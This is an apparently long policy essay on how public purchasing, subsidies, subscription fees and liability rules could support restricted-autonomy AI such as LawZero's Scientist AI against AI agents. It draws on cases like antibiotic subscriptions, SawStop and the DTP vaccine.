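The four companies with defence agreements were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the department had offered all that money to makers of restricted-autonomy AI instead, the offer would have equalled about a thousandth of what four technology companies spent in a year, much of it on data centres for AI. Agencies also buy AI through many other contracts, but even ten times as much public money would be only 1% of the private figure.

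Some of the larger public sums also go to autonomy itself. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 financial year, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. A small company selling an AI adviser also has to compete with nearly free chatbots. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered theirs to federal agencies for $1 for a year. They could afford to because private customers pay for the models and a government office that gets used to a product may pay for it later.

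Ordinary public purchasing therefore can't support a frontier system built separately from the commercial ones. This is a particular problem for Scientist AI as a general product, since it can't start from an existing language model. An adviser based on a commercial model is much cheaper because its maker pays only to access, restrict and test the model. But the maker then depends on a supplier that earns most of its money from agents.

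Government purchasing could easily support a specialised system such as a guardrail. If LawZero grows to the 100 staff it hopes for, at $300,000 each, its payroll would be $30 million a year, excluding computing costs. At the earlier hypothetical price of 1 cent per check, a guardrail would need 3 billion checks a year to cover that payroll. The US government has about two million civilian employees, so each employee's agents would have to take about six checked actions per working day, which is plausible for an office that uses agents regularly.

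Public buyers also account for a much larger share of some markets than of AI as a whole. A national health service may run nearly all of a country's breast screening. If it screens 2 million women a year and pays $3 per woman for software that helps radiologists, it guarantees the maker $6 million a year. That won't pay for a frontier model, but it could sustain a small company, and rivals would have to meet the service's specification to win the business. Tax offices, courts and air traffic control have similar power over the specialised software they use.

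To guarantee a market, a government would have to promise to buy a minimum quantity. The defence agreements had ceilings of $200 million but did not commit the department to spending that much, and lenders will not lend much against money that may never arrive. Anthropic went from a valued supplier to a banned one in a few months, so any seller would be wise to discount a promise that depends on one official's view of AI safety. A five-year contract with payments due on cancellation would be safer for the seller, but it would commit the public to a product that might be out of date within two years.

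## Public money for development and operation

A government can also pay for restricted-autonomy AI that other people will use. It can fund research, pay for a finished product, or cover the cost of running one.

A research grant is paid before anyone knows whether the product will work. It lets a laboratory with no sales get started, but the public loses the money if the project fails. A pull incentive is a public payment for a finished product, often regardless of how much people use it. The developer has to raise the money to build the product first, and gets nothing from the government if it fails. A running subsidy continues for as long as people use the product, so a popular product costs the government more.

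In the hypothetical invoice case, with a 5% error rate, a subsidy of a little over $4 per review would persuade a buyer who bears a fifth of the losses to pay for review. Subsidizing 100 million reviews a year would cost about $400 million. If the error rate fell to 1%, the government would have to pay more than $8.80 per review, and the reviews would no longer prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Research into cheaper review may be better value, since a large enough advance would make the subsidy unnecessary.

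### When temporary support is enough

Economists have asked a similar question about clean energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) models an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one. Researchers improve whichever input's technology pays better to work on, and each discovery builds on earlier ones in the same technology.

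A technology that is ahead attracts research because it has a larger market and more knowledge to build on. The one that is behind has a higher price, which attracts some research too. The outcome depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. An ε of 3 means that when the clean input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, buyers use about 3% more of it relative to the dirty one. If both technologies are equally easy to improve, and leaving out a small adjustment for research under way, then

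return to clean research ÷ return to dirty research ≈ (A_c ÷ A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies. The economists set α, the share of machines in the cost of making each input, at a third. If the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research when ε is 3, and less than 2% as much when ε is 10. Without intervention, researchers would keep improving the dirty technology and the gap would widen.

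A large enough subsidy for clean research reverses this. Once the clean technology is ahead, companies profit more from clean research and continue it without the subsidy. Closer substitutes require a larger subsidy at first, but they also give companies a stronger incentive to do clean research afterwards. A temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster if ε is at least 1 ÷ (1 − α), or 1.5 here, and the government starts before too much damage has occurred. When ε is between 1 and 1.5, research still moves to the clean technology, but a growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently.

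The best policy in the model combines research subsidies with a tax on the dirty input, because a subsidy alone does little to reduce pollution from existing technology in the meantime. Delay makes the switch harder, since the dirty technology's lead grows every year. AI agents already have most of the private investment, so a government that wants to redirect research towards restricted-autonomy AI faces the same problem.

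### What an agent maker can copy

The model assumes that discoveries in one technology do not improve the other. For example, a better solar panel doesn't make a coal plant burn coal more efficiently. But in AI, a discovery made for one kind of product can improve another. If public money produces a more accurate AI model for an invoice adviser, an agent maker may be able to use the same methods in an agent that pays invoices.

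Suppose agents score 100 on some scale of quality, advisers score 50, and a public programme adds 10 points a year to advisers. If agents did not improve, advisers would catch up in five years. If agent makers could copy half of every gain, advisers would catch up in ten years, with both at 150. If they could copy all of it, the gap would stay at 50 points, and the public would have paid to improve agents as much as advisers. Agent makers' own research would leave advisers further behind in each case.

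An adviser as intelligent as the agent would still need a clerk, and could lose the sale because of the clerk's time alone. Research into faster review would narrow the agent's advantage, but an agent that asks for approval on large payments can use the results too.

Scientist AI is harder to copy in full because its restriction comes from how LawZero would train it. An agent maker could still build the predictor into an agent, which would use its predictions to plan. It could also train its own model on the predictor's answers. LawZero could keep its methods secret or license them only for systems that cannot act. That would slow copying but also make it harder for outsiders to check the safety claims.

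Restricted-autonomy AI therefore only partly meets the condition for temporary support. An adviser competing for ordinary work would probably need support for as long as agents were on sale. A guardrail is more likely to need only temporary support because it is sold to users of agents and doesn't have to overtake the agents themselves, but it must stay ahead of the guardrails that agent makers build.

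### An approved antibiotic and a bankrupt company

New antibiotics also have a social value that sales don't capture. Bacteria develop resistance to drugs that doctors use widely, so doctors reserve a new antibiotic for patients older ones can't cure. Everyone else benefits from knowing the drug is available, but a company that charges by the dose earns nothing from that.

The American company Achaogen developed plazomicin, sold as Zemdri, for complicated urinary tract infections. The US government helped pay for the research, and the FDA approved the drug in June 2018. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reports that Zemdri brought in $0.8 million between its launch in July and the end of the year. Achaogen lost $186 million in 2018, and its cash fell from $164 million to $31 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

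That June, Achaogen (2019) announced agreements to sell nearly all its assets for about $16 million plus possible royalties. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2020), which handled the sales, reports that the American subsidiary of the Indian drug maker Cipla paid $4.65 million, plus contingent payments, for certain rights to plazomicin. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization had added the drug to its list of essential medicines, according to *Antibiotic developer Melinta files for bankruptcy* (2019), by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. Melinta, a second antibiotic company, filed for bankruptcy that December.

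Achaogen faced competition as well as sparing use. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* gives estimated sales of $92.7 million in a year for ceftazidime-avibactam, another new drug for highly resistant infections, so hospitals were buying such drugs, but mostly from a competitor. Even sales at that level may not be enough. An analyst quoted in BioWorld's *A decade of incentives to promote antibiotic development* (2019) said that all but two of the antibiotics launched in the United States over ten years sold less than $150 million a year, which barely covered the cost of keeping them on the market.

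BioWorld also reports that research grants and regulatory incentives drew investors into antibiotics, but many later lost interest. The grants made drugs cheaper to produce but not more profitable to sell. Funders still pay for research. In November 2026, the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $60 million over four years to CARB-X, a partnership that funds the early development of antibiotics and related products (CARB-X, 2026). A grant for restricted-autonomy AI could similarly help bring a product to market without making it profitable to sell.

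### The UK's antibiotic subscription

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has tried paying for antibiotics by subscription. A company receives a fixed annual fee based on the drug's value to the health service, however many patients take it. The first two contracts date from July 2022, according to *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. They covered cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, which had outsold plazomicin. Each fee was £10 million a year, and National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reported plans to allow up to £20 million.

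In the full scheme, an expert panel scores each drug and places it in one of four bands. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out the fees for England, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland can add their own to these.

| Band | Share of the maximum score | Annual fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 80% or more | £20 million |
| Critical | 70–79% | £15 million |
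| Priority | 60–69% | £10 million |
| Important | 50–59% | £5 million |

Contracts run for three years at first, and the NHS can extend them to a total of 15. A breakthrough drug could therefore earn £300 million, but its maker can plan on only the first £60 million. The NHS can reduce even that by moving the drug to a lower band or ending the contract if the drug's value falls. In return, the company must guarantee supply and must not base its sales staff's pay on how much of the drug they sell.

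The scheme is late. NHS England invited bids in August 2024, and its tender notice said contracts would start on 1 April 2026. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the NHS would probably award them in November and start them in the first quarter of 2027 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials*, 2026). Marshall (2026) reports in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* that a government progress report of 4 December also gave 2027 as the starting date.

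So far the scheme has shown that a health service can put a price on keeping an antibiotic available and that companies will accept it, but not that subscriptions lead to new drugs. Both drugs in the pilot were already on the market, and a new antibiotic takes far longer to develop than the four years since the first contracts. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) praised the subscription model as world-leading but found very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. That finding is mostly about prescribing, diagnosis and hygiene, so it is weak evidence about the subscriptions.

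Achaogen's loss in 2018 was about 14 times the value of one £10 million subscription. The UK has roughly 3% of the world economy, so if every country paid in proportion to its economy, the total would be about £330 million, enough to keep many antibiotics on sale. Other countries are considering the subscription model. The EU adopted a reform of its drug laws on 25 November 2026, and the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) includes a call for Germany to use the voluntary subscription model.

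### A subscription for AI

One advantage of a fixed fee for restricted-autonomy AI is that, unlike charging by usage, it brings the company no extra revenue when customers delegate more. The contract could also end the payments if the company gave its product the power to act alone.

But the fee would keep the adviser on sale without giving anyone a reason to choose it. A doctor whose patient has an infection that older drugs can't cure will prescribe the new antibiotic without any persuasion, whereas an accounts department with a subsidised adviser and a cheap agent will often use the agent.

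The government would also have to decide what the AI was worth. The NHS panel can judge an antibiotic by whether it kills particular bacteria, but a panel judging an AI would need evidence about disasters that may happen once in a thousand years of use. It might end up paying developers for good documentation rather than for safety.

AI products also become outdated faster than antibiotics. About 30 months will have passed between the NHS's invitation to bid and the first contracts under the full scheme. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks agents can complete would become about 300 times longer in that time. A product that was good enough when its maker applied might then be useless when the first payment arrived. An AI scheme would need to reassess products every few months, which would make the seller's income less dependable.

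A fixed fee for unlimited use can also give the seller a reason to discourage use, because each check has a computing cost. Suppose a government pays $20 million a year for unlimited use of a guardrail, and each check costs the seller 1 cent. The fee covers 2 billion checks, and the seller loses money on every check after that. A fixed fee for development plus a small charge for each check would avoid this.

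### A submarine reactor becomes the standard

Public money can also determine which design everyone uses. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (Cowan, 1990) traces the success of the light-water reactor to the US Navy. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers in the 1950s were also working on reactors using heavy water, gas or liquid sodium, and nobody knew which design would produce the cheapest electricity.

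Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, needed a reliable reactor that was small enough for a submarine and could be ready soon. He chose light water for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The government then adapted an aircraft-carrier reactor project into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 with a capacity of 60 megawatts. It wanted a working plant quickly, partly for Cold War prestige, and light water was the design it had ready.

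Government support continued after a market appeared. The United States supplied enriched uranium on favourable terms and helped European buyers finance American reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had learned the technology through government work, sold complete plants at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost money on many of them to build the market. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light-water reactors in 1969. Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's operating power reactors.

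Cowan's explanation is that engineers learn from each plant how to build the next one more cheaply, so a design with an early lead becomes more attractive to the next buyer. Suppose the first light-water plant costs $100 million, the first plant of a rival design costs $90 million, and each doubling of the number built cuts a design's cost by 10%. After eight light-water plants, the next costs about $73 million. A buyer will choose it over the rival at $90 million, although the rival would also have fallen to about $66 million if eight of them had been built.

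Cowan cites engineers and economists who considered light water inferior to some of the alternatives. That judgement is hard to confirm, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors for longer, and its experience suggests they were not easy to build. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, did not generate power until 1983. The navy may or may not have picked a worse design, but it chose one to suit a submarine, and power companies ended up with the same design.

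For restricted-autonomy AI, the timing of public funding matters most. The navy paid for its reactor before a civilian market existed, when one customer's money could give a design a decisive lead. AI agents already have the customers and the experienced engineers. Heavy government funding for non-agentic AI in 2015 might have had an effect like the navy's, but the same sum would now be a much smaller share of the field's spending.

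Governments should also worry about backing the wrong design. Scientist AI is one approach among several, alongside simple rules, guardrails built from ordinary models and better tools for human review. If each of three projects had an independent 20% chance of success, funding all three would give a 49% chance that at least one worked. Funding only one would be better if the extra money raised its chance of success above 49%. The argument for funding only one is that training a capable predictor may require a minimum amount of computing power, and if splitting the money left all three projects below that minimum, they would all fail.

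### LawZero's funding

LawZero has moved from philanthropy to mostly public money in a little over a year. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reported that it started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. By August 2025, a Gates Foundation grant had brought the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

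In February 2026, Canada's government signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero wanted to raise enough to employ more than 200 people. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

The money is for a larger research team and much more computing power. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will set up dedicated computing in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, and open an office in Berlin. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, lists the eventual uses as a guardrail for other advanced models, scientific discovery and a better understanding of AI's risks. The funding is stated as "up to" an amount, so LawZero may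 receive less. Fortin's account mentions no payment dates or research milestones, and its clearest expectations are about where LawZero will put its computers and staff.

Both governments have motives besides safety. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the alliance they launched in February, which aims to make them less dependent on foreign technology. The accompanying declaration named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. The goal of independence makes the funding easier to defend to voters who have never heard of Scientist AI, but it also means that a government could be satisfied with a good Canadian data centre even if the guardrail didn't work, much as the navy could be satisfied with a reactor that suited submarines.

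### US$216 million beside a frontier company

Bloomberg Law's *Bill Gates’ Breakthrough, BMW and Canada Back Lithium Refiner* (2026) equated C$15 billion with US$10.8 billion in January, a rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. At that rate, C$300 million is US$216 million. The table lists this amount alongside figures from Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing, as reported by Fortune.

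| Amount | US dollars | Multiple of LawZero's public funding |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum from Canada and Germany | $216 million | 1 |
| Anthropic's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | 2.6 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 79 |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | About $895 billion | About 4,100 |

Anthropic averaged $185 million a day in revenue over the quarter, so it took in the equivalent of the whole public commitment to LawZero in about 28 hours.

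The comparison exaggerates LawZero's disadvantage somewhat. Anthropic has to spend much of its revenue on serving customers, and the $895 billion covers several years of computing and infrastructure for both customers and research. LawZero also doesn't need a sales force or a chatbot for millions of people. But even if only 1% of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments went to training new models, that would be about $9 billion, 41 times what the two governments have offered.

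### What the money can build

Suppose LawZero spends the full US$216 million over three years, pays an average of $300,000 per employee and rents AI chips at $2 an hour each. These figures are hypothetical, and the table leaves out the cost of offices and data, as well as the remaining philanthropic money.

| | 100 staff | 200 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay over three years | $90 million | $180 million |
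| Left for computing | $126 million | $36 million |
| Chips running around the clock | About 2,400 | About 700 |

Either budget would pay for a serious research programme. LawZero could convert large amounts of text into the labelled form that Scientist AI needs, train moderate-sized predictors from scratch, and test whether they catch dangerous actions that ordinary guardrails miss. That test may be the most useful part of the work, because an agent maker, an insurer or another government could use the results to decide whether to pay for a larger version.

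Neither budget would pay for a rival to the best commercial models. The largest developers train on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and Scientist AI can't save money by starting from somebody else's language model. Waters quotes Bengio as saying that a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it watches. If he is right, the shortfall is a problem. If a smaller predictor can recognise a fraudulent payment or a dangerous command without being able to plan one, either budget would achieve much more. LawZero could also make a predictor for one field, such as payments or laboratory safety, and leave other fields to other developers.

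The guardrail would also cost money to run. If companies asked it to check a trillion actions a year at 1 cent each, the annual bill would be $10 billion, and US$216 million would cover about eight days. If the cost of running the same check fell to a quarter each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI workloads, the annual bill would fall to about $156 million after three years. But smarter agents would probably need smarter and more expensive checks. Public money can therefore plausibly pay for LawZero's development, but companies that use agents would have to pay most of the operating cost.

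### Funding that ends, systems nobody uses and research that leaks

Riehl notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. If the two governments pay the full US$216 million, they will have supplied about 86% of its US$251 million in funding, with the other $35 million coming from donors. A new government could decline to renew the funding or ask for work that does more for local industry. Having two government funders reduces this risk a little, since one election can't end both commitments. A team of 200 at $300,000 each a year would spend the US$216 million in 3.6 years, before buying any computing power. If LawZero instead invested the money and spent a 4% annual return, it would have $8.6 million a year indefinitely, enough to employ about 29 people but not to buy computing power as well.

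Governments also fund AI agents. The Government of Canada (2025) has a programme of up to C$300 million to help small and medium-sized companies buy computing power, which they can use for agents. The government's support for LawZero doesn't commit it to preferring restricted-autonomy AI elsewhere.

A public system could also work as designed and have few users. Offices might ignore a good adviser because their accounting software already includes an agent. If the system is a guardrail, the agent's maker might refuse to let it see each action in time to intervene. Funders could reduce these risks by withholding part of the money until an outside company has used the system on real work for perhaps six months. Tying payment to the number of users could backfire, though, because the easiest way to attract more users may be to loosen the limits on the system's autonomy.

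Funding a system that few people use is less wasteful if the system serves as a reserve, like an antibiotic that doctors rarely prescribe. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an accident forces governments to shut down most agents, and that having a working adviser ready would save the economy $10 billion in a shutdown. Keeping one ready would be worth up to $200 million a year, even if hardly anyone used it before then. The adviser would have this value only if it stayed up to date and enough people knew how to use it. A guardrail has no reserve value because it prevents harm only while somebody is running it.

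The research may also improve agents. In announcing the Gates Foundation's grant, LawZero (2025) said that Scientist AI would help with scientific research and drug discovery as well as guardrails. A system that is good at predicting the results of experiments would be valuable to an agent that designs them. If agent makers copied a method that made their guardrails catch more dangerous actions, the public would get much of the safety it had paid for, even if LawZero never sold anything. But public funding meant to help less autonomous AI catch up with agents could increase the agents' lead if their makers copied a method that improved long-term planning.

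LawZero could reduce that risk by publishing its safety tests while restricting access to its strongest predictors. It would have to decide case by case what to release, because a predictor that gets better at forecasting harm also gets better at forecasting what an action will do.

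## Liability and insurance that charge autonomy for its accidents

Liability makes firms pay for the harm that riskier products cause. In the break-even condition, this raises λ, the share of the losses that the responsible firm bears. Unlike public funding, which makes the safer product cheaper, liability needs no public budget. It also needs no list of forbidden systems, and a firm may use any agent whose accidents it can afford.

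### From lawsuits to premiums

If outsiders could recover all their losses from the buyer, λ would be 1, and the buyer would pay for review whenever its benefit to society exceeded its cost. If the law makes the agent's seller pay instead, the seller adds the expected cost to the price, and the buyer faces much the same choice.

A manager can easily ignore a lawsuit that may come in ten years, but not an annual premium. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $30,000 to cover that and its own costs. If a guardrail halves the risk and the insurer halves the premium, any guardrail that costs less than $15,000 a year pays for itself.

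An insurer with many customers can also learn which products are dangerous, but its premiums have to reflect what it learns. If careful and careless firms pay the same premiums, insurance removes the incentive to be careful created by liability.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care. By the test the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Applied to human approval, this test is society's version of the break-even condition, h < d·p·L. In the hypothetical case, skipping the $10 review is therefore careless at a 5% error rate, but at 1% the firm can skip it and owe its victims nothing.

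Under strict liability, a firm must pay for harm whether or not anyone proves it was careless. The court therefore doesn't have to estimate error rates or how many errors a reviewer would have caught, which is difficult even for specialists when the AI is new.

Unlike negligence, strict liability also affects how much firms use agents, a difference the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1980. Suppose each action by an agent earns its owner $5 and causes accidents that cost outsiders $8 on average. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care wouldn't pay for those accidents, so it could run the agent a million times and leave society $3 million worse off. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $3 per action and stop.

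But if the agent earned $12 per action, the firm would pay the $8 and keep using it without review, and society would gain. Strict liability makes firms pay for accidents, so it helps the seller of an adviser only if the adviser prevents enough of them.

### Harm that liability misses

Some victims never find out who harmed them. If an agent leaks a supplier's bank details and a fraudster uses them two years later, the supplier may have no idea where the fraudster got them. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm, a firm that is strictly liable for all of it will still pay for only a quarter. Courts could in principle award four times the loss in the traced cases, but they would need to know how much harm goes untraced.

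Other firms can't afford to pay for the harm their agents might cause. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only its $10 million, so its expected loss is $10,000. A guardrail that halves the risk would be worth $500,000 a year to society but only $5,000 to the company, so the company would refuse to buy it for $50,000. Requiring the company to carry $1 billion of insurance would solve this, because the premium would be at least $1 million and the guardrail would cut it by about half.

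That solution needs an insurer willing to sell the policy, and some losses are too rare or too large to price. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. AI accidents may also happen together, because many firms use the same model. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If the firms instead share a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average payout is $100 million a year in both cases, but the $10 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

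The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy for catastrophic risks. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, which would have been too expensive for anyone to pay for. This would give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes, provided that smaller accidents of the same kind come first.

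### SawStop and the Osorio verdict

In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a device that detects when a table saw's blade touches skin. According to the trade magazine JLC's *Table-Saw Lawsuit Rattles Power-Tool Industry*, it stops the blade and drops it below the table within 5 milliseconds. Gass offered the technology to the big toolmakers, including Ryobi in 2000, but none adopted it. His company began selling its own saws instead.

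The table shows several estimates of how much the device adds to the cost of a saw. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collected them in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

| Estimate | Added cost per saw |
|---|---|
| SawStop, materials and labour (2012) | $58 |
| Another manufacturer, materials and labour (2012) | $74 |
| SawStop, retail price of a small bench saw (2015) | No more than $150 |
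| Toolmakers' trade group, before royalties (2012) | $100 to $800 |
| CPSC, small bench saw (2021 dollars) | $193 to $651 |

Even the high estimates are small compared with the cost of the injuries. CPSC estimated that about 49,000 blade injuries a year needed medical treatment, at an average cost of $80,650 including pain and suffering. It put the expected injury costs over a bench saw's ten-year life at $3,503. The agency assumed that devices like SawStop would prevent 90% of that, or about $3,150, for a total cost of $338 to $1,210 per saw.

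A buyer might still choose the cheap saw because someone else may be the one injured, as in Carlos Osorio's case. His employer, a flooring contractor, bought a $179 Ryobi at Home Depot, and in April 2005 Osorio's hand slipped into the blade. A jury awarded him $1.5 million, and Torruella (2011), in *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, upheld the award on appeal. The jury found Osorio 35% at fault, but this did not reduce his damages because the jury also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty, which in Massachusetts is close to strict liability.

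One verdict gave manufacturers little financial reason to redesign their saws. CPSC's figures imply sales of about 517,000 bench saws a year, so adding $150 to the cost of each would total about $78 million a year. Manufacturers would have to expect roughly 52 verdicts of this size every year before the device saved them money. Osorio also alleged that the companies had together declined to adopt the device because they understood that if one did, courts would be harder on the rest. If so, the threat of liability helped keep a safer design off the market.

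Ryobi argued that SawStop would turn its light, cheap saw into a heavier and more expensive product. An agent's maker could similarly argue that compulsory approval turns an agent into a different product that buyers don't want. In Osorio's case, the appeals court let the jury balance the extra cost and weight against the danger. A jury that judged an AI agent this way could find it defective for lacking an approval step, but another jury could decide the opposite on similar facts.

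### What kept the safer saw on sale

Official standards did little for SawStop. UL, which publishes voluntary safety standards, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on requiring this kind of protection, and both proposals failed. Gass and his colleagues had petitioned CPSC for a mandatory standard in 2003. The agency started work on one in 2011, proposed it in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. The agency withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

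SawStop survived because some buyers would pay for it. Its cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, when other bench saws started at $129. Patents kept rivals away from those buyers. Bosch launched a competing saw whose safety system left the blade undamaged, but in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission banned its import for infringing two SawStop patents. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reports that the German group TTS bought SawStop that July. TTS may have expected a compulsory standard, since the CPSC had proposed one two months earlier, but SawStop had been selling saws for over a decade without one.

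The patents also limited how many people the invention protected. ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* gives cost and patents as the reasons blade-sensing saws did not spread further. In February 2024 SawStop promised to give up one important patent once a mandatory standard took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Two CPSC commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), were unconvinced. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"*, they pointed out that the company held more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder, the maker of another rival system.

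Liability may have encouraged some workshops and schools to buy SawStops, but the evidence that customers and patents helped SawStop is much stronger. A company making restricted-autonomy AI would find it hard to get similar patent protection, since developers can usually find another way to make software ask for approval.

Wet wood can trigger the saw's brake, so users can switch the protection off for a cut, but it switches back on when the saw restarts. Developers could easily copy this by having an agent go back to asking for approval at the start of each session.

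### Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine

The old whooping cough vaccine contained whole killed bacteria. Doctors gave it with diphtheria and tetanus vaccines in a single injection, called DTP. It often caused fever and swelling, and occasionally seizures. Many parents blamed it for permanent brain damage, especially after a 1982 television documentary. Later research gave that claim little support. In 2006, Berkovic and colleagues found that 11 of 14 patients with supposed vaccine damage had mutations in a gene linked to severe epilepsy.

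Lawsuits nearly ended the US supply of DTP vaccine. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 it charged $11.40 a dose and attributed $8 of that to liability.

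That $8 shows how much liability can change a price, even when the main accusation is probably wrong. The difference would have given a safer vaccine a large advantage, but American companies did not yet have one to sell. Liability immediately threatened a vaccine that prevented far more harm than it caused.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988, families have had to apply to a federal compensation programme before they can sue. They don't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act also bars lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer could have designed a safer vaccine.

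### Why the safer vaccine won

The replacement, called an acellular vaccine, contains only a few purified parts of the bacterium. It costs more to make but causes fewer fevers and sore limbs. Japan had used acellular vaccines since 1981. US regulators approved one for older children's booster doses in 1991 and for babies in 1996. In 1997 the government's vaccine advisers recommended it over the old whole-cell vaccine for every childhood dose, and American doctors soon stopped using the old one.

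Congress had removed most of the threat of lawsuits years before that switch, so liability cannot have driven it directly. The new tax didn't favour the safer product either, because Congress taxed both kinds of vaccine at the same rate. But the lawsuits had helped start the search for a replacement, and the 1986 Act required the government to promote vaccines with fewer side effects. Public money then funded large trials in Sweden and Italy.

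The official recommendation mattered more to sales, since doctors follow the recommended schedule and parents rarely choose between brands. The higher price put few families off because of public purchasing. From 1994, a federal programme bought vaccines for roughly half of American children. Britain had far fewer lawsuits, but it also switched in 2004, when its health service changed the vaccine it bought.

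Protection from the acellular vaccine fades sooner. Klein and colleagues found in 2012 that a child's odds of catching whooping cough rose by 42% with each year after the fifth dose. The United States recorded more than 48,000 cases that year, the most since 1955. Many poorer countries still use the whole-cell vaccine, which is cheaper and protects for longer.

A parent can sue over a seizure that follows an injection but can hardly sue because a vaccine wore off and a neighbour's baby became ill. Liability therefore favours products that reduce the harms people sue over, which may not be the products that do the most good. For example, if a hospital replaced a fast diagnostic agent with an adviser, it might face fewer claims over wrong treatment while more patients got sicker waiting for a doctor. A compensation fund for AI accidents would also need to charge risky systems more than safe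 ones, which the vaccine tax did not do.

### The new European directive

Since the 1980s, European law has made manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of carelessness, but it was unclear whether this applied to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026 by counting software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. Companies cannot use a contract to avoid liability to injured people.

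National parliaments have to put the directive into their own laws. In a June 2026 update, the law firm Covington (2025) described ten countries and listed only Hungary as having finished. Nine were keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland's bill left it out. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because its makers often can't predict how it will fail.

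The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) normally requires the victim to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so it does not impose pure strict liability. But it makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. The directive's introduction adds that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

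The larger limitation is the kind of harm that counts.

| If a defective AI... | Does its maker owe compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| gives a patient a dangerous dose | Yes |
| permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| pays $40,000 of a company's money to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
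| rejects a job applicant because of her sex | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

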